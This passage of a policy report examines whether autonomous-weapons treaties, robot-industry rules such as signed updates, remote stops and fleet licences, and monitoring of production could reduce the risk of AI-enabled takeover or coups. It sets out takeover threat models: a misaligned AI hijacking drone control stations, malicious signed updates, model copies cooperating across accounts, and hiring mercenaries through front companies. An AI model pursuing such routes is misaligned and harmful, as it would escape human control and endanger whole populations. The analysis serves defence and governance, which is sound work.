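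The draft could have more effect on habits of delegation. It tells states to train the people who use these weapons, to limit how many attacks a weapon can make on its own, and to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An army that followed this guidance for ten years would have more officers able to take decisions back from AI. But states could comply in form only, because an approval that had become a formality might still satisfy the rule. Turkey said in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations that it doesn't read "control and human judgment" as requiring constant direct control.

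The draft doesn't limit the number of drones or drone factories. It includes a rule against manufacturing autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, but a factory could still make unlimited numbers of those that can. If the rules made autonomous weapons less attractive, armies might order more piloted drones from the same factories.

### Piloted drones and later robots

Takeover risk depends on who controls the weapons, which a ban on autonomous weapons restricts only indirectly, by requiring a person to operate them. Before AGI, that requirement makes a takeover harder, because a plotter can't use a fleet of piloted drones without pilots. AGI could remove this obstacle by doing the pilots' work.

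Suppose that in 2032 an army keeps strictly to a treaty limiting autonomous weapons and owns two million piloted drones, none of which can choose a target. If a misaligned AI broke into the control stations, it could fly as many drones as the available links allowed. The AI and the drones together would make up an autonomous weapon that the treaty forbids, but the treaty wouldn't restrain the AI. The AI would still need people to prepare and launch the drones.

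The treaty would still make the hijacking harder. Defenders can jam or cut the link that a piloted drone depends on, whereas a drone with its own targeting software may fly on without one. People in the control stations could also notice that someone else was flying the drones and turn off the power. These advantages are modest, and they would shrink if the army had already moved its pilots' work to a few large computer centres.

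The treaty would do less to limit robots that AI-run industry builds after AGI. The December draft's definition does not cover a warehouse robot until someone arms it, so a company planning a coup could build a million of them before arming any.

A treaty could matter more if an army ordered AGI-built weapons openly. The chair of the expert group explained in the United Nations transcript that the agreed definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Under that definition, a general couldn't avoid the rules by calling an armed robot a guard or a porter. If the treaty were binding, courts, legislators and officers would have a legal reason to object before the army replaced its soldiers. This is probably the most that weapons limits could do about the post-AGI route, and only if the treaty were still in force.

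### Could anyone check compliance?

Arms control has worked best when inspectors could measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Experts told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

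Inspectors can't reliably tell from a drone's hardware whether it is autonomous. Two drones can have the same camera, motor and processor, and differ only in whether their software waits for a pilot's approval. An inspector could examine the software, but the army could install another version the next day. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for working out what an AI system does from its internal structure aren't mature enough to provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

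States may also refuse inspections. Turkey declared that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data. Battlefield evidence is poor too because, as Anews points out, public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

The capability-based definition helps with one kind of cheating. If a drone already contains software that can choose targets, it counts as an autonomous weapon even if the army says it always keeps that function off. A drone that would gain the ability after a ten-minute update is a harder case. Rules that included such drones might cover most modern drones, and armies would never agree to that. But leaving them out would let a state legally build a huge fleet and make it autonomous overnight.

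Inspectors could still look for indirect signs, such as a state having a million supposedly piloted drones but only two thousand trained pilots. Neighbours could also watch military exercises to see whether swarms kept flying after someone jammed their links. Such signs might reveal a large programme, but not a force of a few hundred robots in a palace, which might be enough for a coup.

### Would a treaty last into the period after AGI?

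Timing alone makes it doubtful that limits would reduce takeover risk. The experts' mandate runs to the end of 2028, and states would still have to adopt and ratify anything binding. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s, the rules might take effect just when armies had the most reason to break them.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would slow an army down. If one officer took five seconds to approve each of a thousand drone attacks, the approvals would take about 83 minutes. An enemy whose AI needed no approval could attack within seconds. The army could employ more officers, but AGI would also make the battle faster and more complicated, so each approval would become either slower or less meaningful. Both sides might prefer to keep people in charge and still abandon the requirement for fear that the other would do so first.

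Bogosian argues that arms control seems to work only while the weapons aren't vital to national security. This is too pessimistic about nuclear arms, where rivals accepted limits on weapons they considered vital. But Fujimoto and Benz note that one of those limits, New START's cap on American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. A nuclear state that leaves a treaty also needs time to build more missiles, whereas a state could make piloted drones autonomous with a software update.

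The pressure is much weaker for forces at home. No foreign enemy would force a government to give its presidential guard or riot police weapons that attack people without approval. A state could ban such weapons from domestic use without waiting for its rivals, while keeping fast air defences at the front. That narrower rule would address the ICRC's concern about law enforcement, and would address coups more directly than battlefield rules. A leader planning a coup might ignore the ban, but until then it would give officials a reason to refuse to buy the weapons.

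A treaty without the great powers could be useful for the same reason. Human Rights Watch points out that states negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't limit the largest arsenals, which matter most for a takeover by misaligned AI. It could still make a coup harder in the countries that joined, because the weapons most useful to a plotter are those in the plotter's own capital.

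### The Future of Life Institute and its critics

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, argues that people worried about AI catastrophe should care more about autonomous weapons. It believes small drones that attack people could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill a great many people without an army. With guns and tanks, the number of deaths depends much more on how many people take part. FLI also thinks fast, unpredictable machines could start or escalate wars.

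The first of these arguments closely matches the worry about coups. If one person can do what used to take a battalion, that person no longer needs soldiers who might refuse. But a swarm that could kill a crowd might still be poor at governing a city.

Bogosian wrote his reply after Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the UN for a ban in 2017, and he thinks the campaign overstates the harms. One fear is that robots would make war more common. Bogosian calculates that if half of those who die in war are civilians and robots replaced all the soldiers, wars of the same size would have to become more than twice as common before total deaths rose. In his model, wars would become that common only if governments consider the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines to be more than a third of everything they lose by going to war. He considers either outcome possible.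 He adds that the same objection would apply to remotely piloted weapons, since they also keep soldiers out of danger.

Bogosian argues that protecting one kind of weapon from hijacking by a very advanced AI would achieve little, because the AI would have many other tools, including manipulation, biotechnology and its own robots. This is persuasive for superintelligence, but less so for an AI that had just reached human level and had no robots yet, or for a human plotter, who might never have the other tools.

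He also expects AI that can reason about military duties to be as sceptical of strange or unlawful orders as soldiers are. That depends on how the army trains it, since a system trained to follow every authorised command might use its reasoning to work out how to carry out a coup.

Other sceptics say that an AI without robots could hire human fighters, perhaps by paying mercenaries through front companies without revealing that it was an AI. Autonomous weapons are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, and limits on them can't rule one out. However, an AI that had to hire thousands of people would run the same risk of leaks and refusals as a human plotter. Weapons limits could reduce takeover risk mainly by making plotters recruit people again. The sceptics' point would be much stronger if AI became persuasive enough to recruit thousands of fighters easily.

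Bogosian also sees a benefit in military AI. Armies need reliable weapons, and ethics panels and international watchdogs scrutinize machines that kill, so military work could improve safety methods that others could use. But competition could push armies to cut testing, and secrecy could keep the results from others. He disclosed that he had started work on a research proposal for the US Army Research Office but said this hadn't affected his opinions.

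### Rehearsing for AGI

FLI also argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AGI, because both would require the same rival states to agree on what to leave to machines, how to verify compliance and how to avoid a race. Autonomous weapons are unpopular and, FLI says, have few powerful interests behind them. If states can't agree to limit these weapons, they may struggle to agree on limits for far more valuable AI.

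The talks so far provide some practice. Russia, the United States and their critics agreed on a definition, which almost any later rule would need. The 2026 mandate is also stronger than the one from 2021, which gave states ten days of meetings to consider "possible measures". But FLI's founder, Max Tegmark, complained to WAMC that states had settled for talking about the weapons "for the 14th year". If the CCW talks are practice for later negotiations, they suggest that a consensus forum would be far too slow to keep up with AI-run industry.

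A failed treaty might do harm if governments concluded that rules on military AI are hopeless, or if opponents learned how easily they could block such rules. A weak one could reassure legislators who might otherwise have acted, for example with a promise of "human control" that allowed a few seconds per target. Human Rights Watch opposed voluntary measures in 2021 because they wouldn't create new law and could pave the way for widespread use.

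There is little evidence on how large these effects would be, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that practice at negotiating treaties may matter less than the balance of power. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the United States first tried to preserve its lead over the Soviet Union, and arms control began only after much of that lead had disappeared and the arms race had made both sides less secure. If AGI follows the same pattern, the leading country may not want limits until a rival catches up, even if its diplomats have practised on many other treaties.

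Fujimoto and Benz discuss a more modest option, confidence-building measures, through which rivals reduce risk by sharing information without agreeing to limits. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges about autonomous weapons would be one example. Armies could explain how they test military AI or what they would do if they lost control of it. These exchanges wouldn't remove any drones, but states could begin them without settling whether a treaty should be binding.

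### Limits set by an AI supplier

A company can also set limits by refusing to let an army use its AI for certain purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

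A supplier can act much faster than a treaty conference, and its restrictions can apply to the most capable AI, which a treaty might define poorly or too late. The two restrictions that Anthropic defended are relevant to coups, since a leader who wanted to seize power could use mass surveillance to find opponents before using force.

An army can get around one company's restriction by buying from a competitor, and a government can punish the company that refuses. A restriction would be harder to get around if every leading developer adopted it or a legislature wrote it into law. Anthropic said it restricted autonomous weapons because current AI isn't reliable enough, so it might drop the restriction as AI improves, even though more reliable weapons would be more useful for a takeover.

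Relying on suppliers also gives their executives influence over what an army can do. This is a safeguard if the executives refuse to help with a coup, but they are well placed to build a secret loyalty into the systems they supply. If a public contract stated the company's restrictions, legislators could at least see what it had forbidden, and courts could enforce the restrictions against either side.

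## What would governing the robot industry add?

Rules for the robot industry would cover civilian robots from the start, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most of them until someone armed them. This matters on the post-AGI route because companies could sell far more robots to homes and factories than armies would buy as weapons. Makers can also change what a robot does long after selling it by updating its software, and whoever controls a machine that can stack shelves could use it to block a road or assemble drones.

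Today's robots are too few and too clumsy to threaten a state, but production is rising. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an official expects the year's total to pass 100,000, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The half-year figure is already well above the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière counted for 2025.

### RAND's warning about software updates

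Vermeer and colleagues warn that one software update could turn millions of robots over to a hostile AI. They start from a projection that the self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots an AI might control will far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff. The comparison is rough, since it sets robots worldwide against the employees of one country. Their more important point is that many robots may share the same flaw, so an attacker who finds it could use all of them at once.

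They call this a robotics insider threat. A hijacked robot is already inside the home, port or power plant, so the attacker doesn't have to break in. In their worst case, robots and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while hijacked vehicles block the roads and the railway. If robots had also taken over most repair work, there might be too few trained people to restore the ports. Sabotage like this is easier than a takeover because the attacker doesn't have to hold the port afterwards.

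Vermeer and colleagues borrow the principle of least functionality from cybersecurity. A robot should have only the features its job requires, and its maker should have to justify any others. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. But people buy humanoids mainly for their versatility, so the principle would remove the most value from the most useful robots. It would also protect less against AI-run industry than against a terrorist, because a factory full of specialised robot arms can still build drones capable of storming a parliament.

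### Weaknesses in robots on sale today

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI tool to look for security flaws in a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The tool began with only the product names, and people supervised it. It found 38 flaws, 30 of which the researchers rated high or critical. All the lawnmowers shared login details, so the researchers could send commands to any of the 267 connected mowers. The other two products didn't properly check who had written their software updates.

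The researchers conclude that anyone with a good AI tool can now do what used to take specialists months. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the flaws exist. They estimate that the tool made the work three to five times faster, but they didn't measure this under controlled conditions, and a human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, which develops the tool. The flaws were mostly basic, so they are better evidence of careless manufacturing than of AI's skill.

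Humanoids have similar problems. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes an inspection of the Unitree G1, a child-sized Chinese model, that found some serious protections, including two layers of encryption, but also critical weaknesses. A companion brief, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), reports that the robot is easy to take over remotely and persistently sends data out. *Not an Accident* (2026) adds that few people have studied the security of the algorithms that are supposed to keep humanoids from doing harm. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), researchers found 86 flaws in the controllers made by one manufacturer of industrial arms.

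All these flaws help outsiders break in. On the post-AGI route, the greater danger may be an insider, such as the head of a robot company or the AI that writes its software. Rules that keep hackers out could still leave both in full control of the robots.

### Authenticated updates

An authenticated update carries a digital signature, and the robot installs the update only if the signature matches the manufacturer's key. This would stop outsiders from installing false updates. It would also be cheap to add, since phones and computers already use signed updates.

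Vermeer and colleagues go further, suggesting that robots accept updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station, and ignore wireless signals except from authorised controllers. A company could then no longer fix a dangerous fault in minutes, and would have to wait until the robots next charged. The delay would also slow an attacker, but perhaps only by a day if the attacker controlled the charging stations.

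A signature proves who sent an update, not that the update is safe. If an executive orders a malicious update, or a misaligned AI inside the company writes one, the signature will still be genuine. A regulator could require a second signature from an independent laboratory and let only 1% of robots install the update in the first week. That would catch software that misbehaves immediately, but not software that behaves well until a chosen date. Once AI writes most robot software, the laboratory will need AI to review it, and someone will have to make sure the laboratory's AI is trustworthy.

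### A stop that works without the network

An emergency button on a robot's back helps only someone close enough to press it. Stopping a hijacked fleet would require a way to shut robots down from a distance, such as a radio receiver that cuts each robot's power without going through its main computer. Vermeer and colleagues propose shutdown receivers but note that a drone over a crowd can't simply switch off. It should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then head for a safe place to stop.

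Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the research group Convergent Robotics, explain why robots are harder to shut down than software in a data centre. People might have to go to warehouses, hospitals and homes to disable them. If one worker could disable 50 robots a day, 2,000 workers would need ten days to disable a million. Shutting robots down over a permanent network connection would be much faster, but the connection would give attackers a way in. Capable robots might also remove their own safety hardware, since they would have the hands and tools to do it.

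A plotter could capture a radio switch that stops robots across a whole country, just as they could capture a single switch for an army's drones. A false alarm could also stop robots in the middle of hospital work. Local switches would limit both problems, though they would take longer to use.

Robots also have to recharge, so people who control the electricity supply can stop most of them by cutting power to the charging stations. No software update can get around this. Cutting power would stop working only when AI-run industry had its own power plants and enough robots to guard them.

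### Limits on how many robots one account or model can direct

The shared login for the lawnmowers shows the danger of giving one account access to a whole fleet. If no account could direct more than 1,000 robots, an attacker would have to break into at least 1,000 accounts to control a million. A company with 5,000 warehouse robots would need only five accounts and a little extra coordination.

But this limit would do little against a misaligned AI. If the same model ran the robots in all 1,000 accounts, its copies might cooperate without breaking into anything. The limit would have to apply to models as well, so that no single model ran more than, say, a tenth of a country's robots. That would have much greater drawbacks, because most buyers would have to accept something other than the best model, and worse models might cause more accidents. A tenth may also be too many, since Davidson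 suggests that 10% of military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

Vermeer and colleagues list the stricter option of banning AGI from robot controllers and using narrow AI that can only navigate and carry out set tasks. This would give up much of the benefit of AGI, since the industrial growth Binder describes depends on AGI running machines. It would also be hard to enforce, because a narrow controller could move the robot's legs while an AGI in a data centre told it where to walk.

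### Separate suppliers for hardware and control software

If one company makes both a robot's body and the software that controls it, a single executive could build a secret loyalty into the whole machine. A law could require the body and the software to come from different companies. Some companies already form partnerships of this kind. The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out* reports that Unitree, which has just under a fifth of the world humanoid market, recently formed one with the American chip company Nvidia.

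Having two suppliers helps only if each can restrain the other. The hardware maker could build in limits on speed and strength that software can't change, and owners could have the right to replace software they no longer trust. Without such measures, the software supplier would still control every robot that runs its software.

The parts might work together less well, and after an accident each company could blame the other. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) finds that the law is unclear about whether the original manufacturer remains at fault when new AI runs on old hardware. AGI would also weaken the separation, because a hardware maker would no longer need a software partner if AGI could write control software for an unfamiliar robot in an afternoon. And AI-run industry might build most robots for its own factories, so a rule about products on sale would not cover those robots.

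### Licences for large fleets

A government could require a licence from anyone who operates more than, for example, 10,000 robots. The operator would have to disclose who can give the robots orders, whose software they run and how to stop them. Similarly, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised entity to take legal responsibility when a vehicle drives itself.

The United States already requires makers of some foreign-produced robots to disclose their owners, investors, supply chains and manufacturing if they seek conditional approval from the Department of War, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026). A fleet licence would extend this kind of scrutiny to domestic operators.

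Licences would make it harder to assemble a large fleet of robots quietly, and would let officials refuse permission. But they would also give power to whoever issued them. If the Department of War alone decided who could run large fleets, a president planning a coup could have it approve only allies. An independent regulator whose decisions people could challenge in court would be safer. Licences also favour big companies, which can afford the paperwork, so they might cause the concentration of control they are meant to prevent.

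An AI could avoid the threshold by setting up a hundred companies with 9,000 robots each. Regulators would have to add up all the robots under common control, which they can't do unless they know roughly how many exist.

### Foundation's armed humanoid

Vermeer and colleagues would ban weapons on civilian robots, as well as the production and sale of armed robots with AGI for any civilian purpose. Armies could still have them. Several leading robot companies have also promised not to arm their products. The Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics was the first in the industry to join the campaign against autonomous weapons, about twelve years ago.

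Foundation, a San Francisco start-up launched in 2024, makes a humanoid called Phantom and wants to arm it. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a company video from May in which the robot gingerly loads a mortar. Foundation says it has a $24 million contract with the Pentagon and has tested its robots in Ukraine. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, wants to reduce human involvement where speed matters, for example when a robot has less than a minute to act. He argues that American companies can't refuse to arm robots when China and Russia don't share their reluctance.

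The promotional video shows one cautious robot, not an army, but the case reveals two weaknesses in the line between civilian and armed robots. First, voluntary promises don't bind a newcomer who sees a market in breaking them. Second, RAND's proposed ban wouldn't stop Foundation from selling to the Pentagon, even though lifting a heavy object and placing it carefully in a tube is close to ordinary warehouse work. A factory that makes such robots for an army could also make them for warehouses, and vice versa.

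A legal line could still be worth drawing. An executive who secretly armed a private fleet would commit a crime by arming the first robot, so the police could act before there were thousands. The law could also require military robots to use different software and update systems from civilian ones, so that one malicious update couldn't reach both. Armies would pay more, because they would lose some of the savings from civilian mass production. The line wouldn't stop unarmed robots from surrounding a parliament, and AGI would make it less useful by shortening the time between a decision to arm robots and a finished force.

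### The rules that exist

Perlo and colleagues reviewed policy in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. They graded how well existing rules for traditional robots, self-driving vehicles and software agents cover 12 kinds of risk. They found at least partial coverage of physical accidents and privacy, but a serious lack of rules on concentration of power for all three technologies.

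The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 comes closest to a general law on robots. It requires safety testing before sale, covers emergency stops, and forbids a machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". That last rule resembles least functionality, but it may barely constrain a humanoid whose defined task is general household work. Perlo and colleagues doubt that laboratories used to testing materials and locks could judge whether an autonomous robot is safe. They also note that no policy settles whether robots should be allowed to build other robots, which is the central question for an industrial explosion.

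The table compares the six possible rules with the closest ones now in force or in preparation.

| Possible rule | Closest existing rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated updates | International cybersecurity standards for road vehicles | Written for cars, not humanoids |
| Independent stop | EU Machinery Regulation, Chinese humanoid standards | Aimed at accidents, not at an AI that resists |
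| Limit per account or model | EU rule that a remote pilot is responsible for each drone flight | Covers only drones |
| Separate suppliers | None in the review by Perlo and colleagues | Left to the market |
| Fleet licences | US approvals for foreign-made robots, UK law on self-driving vehicles | Neither covers domestic humanoid fleets |
| Civilian and armed robots | Company promises, Chinese export licences | Neither stops sales to a company's own army |

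China published its first national standard system for humanoids in February 2026. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that it covers emergency stops and limits on force. A robot that loses contact with its control system should also default to a safe state, for instance by freezing or slowly lowering its arms. That could let a government stop a hijacked fleet by jamming its signals, but an attacker who could rewrite the robots' software could remove the behaviour first.

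The February system is less binding than it sounds. China is only now planning nine mandatory standards, on subjects such as electrical safety, data and ethics. N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) ("China introduces ethical standards for humanoid robots") reports that each must be drafted within 18 months, and that the robot makers Unitree, UBTECH and AgiBot are among the main drafters of the ethics standard. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would be eight times higher by the end of that period. Most of the ethics proposal concerns privacy and emotional dependence, but it would also give every robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which a fleet licence would need. Global Times reports that, from 29 December, exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, joints and software with military uses.

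In July, the US telecoms regulator, the FCC (2026), stopped authorising new foreign-made advanced robots after government security agencies warned that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". The FCC's fact sheet (2026) defines advanced robots as mobile robots such as humanoids and quadrupeds, which seems to leave out the fixed arms that do much of the work in factories.

The restriction depends on where a robot is made, so an American robot with badly protected updates passes. It also leaves existing foreign models on sale. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* quotes the regulator as saying these models can receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Known flaws would go unrepaired without the updates, but allowing them keeps open the channel that RAND warns about.

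### Would production move elsewhere?

Binder doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion. If one American state banned the robots, he argues, factories would move to neighbouring states, which would collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to give them up, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology.

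This is a strong argument against bans, but judging by Binder's own figures, it seems weak against cheap security rules. His $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. If signatures, shutdown hardware and testing added 10% to its price, the robot would take about four days longer to pay for itself, and few companies would move a factory abroad to avoid that delay.

Delays are more damaging. If output doubles every year and a country waits six months for licences, a rival that doesn't wait ends up producing about 41% more. Limits on fleets or models could do even more damage if they kept the best AI out of most factories. Relocation is therefore a serious objection to these rules, though a weaker one than it is to a ban.

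Rules on making robots are easier to escape than rules on selling them. A company can avoid limits on production by moving, but to sell in Europe, its machines must pass the EU's tests wherever it builds them. Rules on sales may even attract factories. The Straits Times reports that the American restrictions are meant partly to push companies to manufacture in the United States. The restrictions have been in force only since July and cover only new models, so there is little evidence yet of whether they work.

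Rules on sales don't cover robots that stay where they were built and make more robots. A misaligned AI could use such an industry in a permissive country to threaten everyone else, so Binder's objection holds for that danger. The objection is weaker for coups, because a plotter needs robots near the capital. A million robots in another country are of little use unless that country's government joins the plot.

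Governments also have a selfish reason to adopt security rules, because no state wants a rival to be able to hijack its robots. The United States and China are already restricting robots in the name of national security. Neither has the same incentive to limit what its own leaders or favoured companies can do with a robot fleet, though those limits would matter most in a coup.

### If armies' weapons come first

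Most of these rules would do little about the pre-AGI route. They wouldn't apply to an army's drones, and civilian humanoids wouldn't be skilled enough to add much to a coup. Rules for civilian drones would be more relevant, since they most resemble the drones armies use in Ukraine. The FCC restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025, before it turned to humanoids. Armies could also choose to use the same methods to protect their own software updates.

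Signed updates and independent stops would still be worth having, because they prevent ordinary accidents and crimes at low cost. Fleet licences and limits on models are harder to justify unless AI-run industry is a likely source of danger. But waiting is risky if, as Vermeer and colleagues argue, designs and standards are easiest to change while the industry is young. A legislature unsure what order the routes will come in could pass the fleet rules now and have them take effect only when the number of capable robots in the country reached, say, 100,000.

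## Could a dangerous robot buildout be detected in time?

A law that takes effect once a country has 100,000 capable robots works only if somebody counts them. Millions of robots would be hard to hide because they need a lot of factory space, machinery and electricity, but a few thousand, which might be enough for a coup, would be much easier to hide. Observers would also have to recognise the buildout as dangerous while there was still time to stop it.

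### What ten million humanoids would require

Denain and Rivière compared the world output of each component with the number a robot needs to find out which parts would run short. Most parts would not limit production. For example, factories make about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them, of three main types.

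| Reducer | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids this could supply | Needed for 10 million humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 | 60 million |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 | 40 million |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million | 120 million |

Building ten million humanoids a year would take 20 times the current output of planetary reducers. Because other industries also buy reducers, today's output could supply fewer than 500,000 humanoids a year. But even 50,000 could be enough to seize a capital, so the shortage limits an industrial explosion much more than it limits a coup.

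The factories would be large as well. Denain and Rivière start from a 70,000-square-foot plant that the American company Agility built to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million humanoids in a year would require about 110 million square feet, or about ten square kilometres. That is roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, which would take 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

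Nobody could hide an industry of that size. But making 10,000 humanoids a year would take only 110,000 square feet of floor space, less than two football pitches, and 2% of the world's planetary reducers.

Some signs of a buildout would appear before the robots did. Reducer makers would need more machines to cut and grind gears, so machine tool orders should rise before reducer output does. Builders also have to arrange a power connection before a plant can open. Either sign could just as easily come from electric cars or data centres, so observers would learn more from seeing machine tools, reducers and robot plants all expand together.

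### How much warning there would be

The warning time is roughly the time it takes to build the factories and then make a dangerous number of robots, minus the time it takes observers to notice the construction and work out what it is for.

Suppose that a million humanoids would be dangerous, that work on all 20 plants begins at once, and that observers need three months to be sure of what they are seeing. At full speed, the finished plants would make a million robots in just over a month. The construction times below come from Denain and Rivière, except where AI halves them.

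| Where the capacity comes from | Time to build or convert | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| New plants in most Western countries | 2 years or more | 22 months or more |
| Converted American car plants | 6–10 months | 4–8 months |
| New plants in China, at the fastest | 6–9 months | 4–7 months |
| The same Chinese plants if AI halves the time | 3–4.5 months | 1–2.5 months |
| Robot plants that already exist | None | None |

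Halving the construction time cuts the shortest warning in China from four months to one, because observers still need three months. Real plants would take longer to reach full speed, which would add some warning time. The last row could be the most important, because if a country already has the factories for peaceful reasons, a plotter doesn't have to build any.

Watching parts could give more warning than watching buildings. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold in about three years if demand suddenly jumped and people ran the expansion. Anyone tracking reducer makers might see a twentyfold increase coming more than a year ahead. But reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision that computer chips do, so new companies can start making them fairly easily, and an inspector would have to keep finding the new suppliers.

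AI could also design robots that need fewer reducers. Simpler hands would help, and robots have already done high-precision work with basic grippers because their software was good. A robot on wheels would need fewer of the planetary reducers that move a humanoid's legs. But several parts would limit output at similar levels. If a new design halved the need for both planetary and cycloidal reducers, output could rise to a million humanoids before strain wave reducers ran short, and torque sensors would run short at 1.25 million. The AI would have to design around all of these parts, which would take longer than replacing one.

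Designs could also change to use more reducers. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. An inspector who still assumed six planetary reducers per robot could then overestimate the number of robots. Any estimate based on parts needs regular checks against real machines.

Delays in detection would become a bigger problem later if growth accelerated as Forethought expects. If the robot force doubled every month, a three-month delay in confirming a warning would let it grow eightfold. Monitoring would therefore be much more useful in the first years of an industrial explosion than near its end.

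### What satellites can and can't show

Outsiders can learn a lot about a drone plant from commercial satellite images. Researchers at CSIS used them to follow the expansion of a Russian plant at Yelabuga, in Tatarstan, through early 2026. FlightGlobal reports that the complex grew from two buildings in 2021 to 116 buildings, including assembly halls, explosives stores and housing. The surrounding industrial zone grew by 340 hectares in the year to May 2026, according to the Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares*.

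Images can also show whether a factory is busy. In *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed-136 Drone Factory*, Albright, Burkhard and Cheng examined a picture from a late November morning in which snow covered every visible building except the two that made drones. This suggested that those two were busier than the rest. Housing is another clue. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Major Developments at Alabuga SEZ Point to Significant Expansion* describes July 2025 images of hundreds of new residential buildings and a dozen new production facilities, which the institute took as a sign that drone output could rise massively.

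An AI-run factory wouldn't need dormitories, so this clue would disappear just when the factory became most dangerous.

Satellite images of a factory's roof also don't show how many drones it makes. CSIS's figure for Yelabuga, more than 5,500 a month, comes from reports. Ukrainian intelligence believed that Russia planned to make up to 11,000 attack drones of various kinds in August, according to NV's *Russia expanding drone plant in Alabuga, satellite images show*. Making estimates like these requires informants, documents or wreckage as well as images.

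Production can also rise without new construction. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, says it has demonstrated that it can build one robot an hour, or nearly 9,000 a year if production never stopped. It credits this partly to better parts from suppliers and more efficient production lines. Satellite images would not have shown these changes, which we know about because Figure wanted to tell customers and investors.

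A government could require every robot maker to report its monthly output, factory capacity and purchases of key parts. This would cost little, since companies already keep these figures. But a company planning a coup would lie, so someone would have to check the figures.

### Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical plants pose a similar problem, because the equipment and ingredients for ordinary products can also be used to make weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, governments declare the relevant plants and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects some of them. The OPCW (2025) lists 5,502 declared industrial facilities for 2024, of which 5,072 were open to inspection. It inspected 200 of them that year. It visited 39% of the sites that handle the most tightly controlled chemicals but only 3% of the large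 group of ordinary plants. At that rate, an ordinary plant can expect a visit about once every 32 years.

None of the 200 inspections left the inspectors uncertain about compliance, but 108 ended with a request for more information in the declarations, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Exporting and importing states both declare chemical transfers, so the OPCW can compare their figures. The figures didn't match for 567 of 807 transfers above the reporting threshold.

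The same comparison would be useful for reducers. If suppliers report selling 60 million and robot makers report buying 40 million, inspectors should look for the other 20 million. But if 70% of honest entries disagreed because they used different dates or units, the missing reducers would be hard to notice. A robot registry would therefore need common serial numbers and one reporting format from the beginning.

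Deliberate deception is a worse problem than careless paperwork. Syria amended its original declaration of chemical weapons 20 times, adding a production plant and four research sites. Of the 26 issues inspectors had raised since 2014, 19 remained open at the end of 2024. After the Syrian government fell, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025) said there was "no doubt" that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead inspectors, though without success. The inspectors knew that something was wrong, but taking ten years to confirm a suspicion would be far too slow for a robot buildout.

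The OPCW also has no mandate for routine inspections at sites that a state hasn't declared. Another member can request a challenge inspection, but none did in 2024. The convention still had a great success when inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that its members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Declarations work well for governments that intend to comply, and they give inspectors a record to use against those that don't.

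### Inspectors at the gates of missile plants

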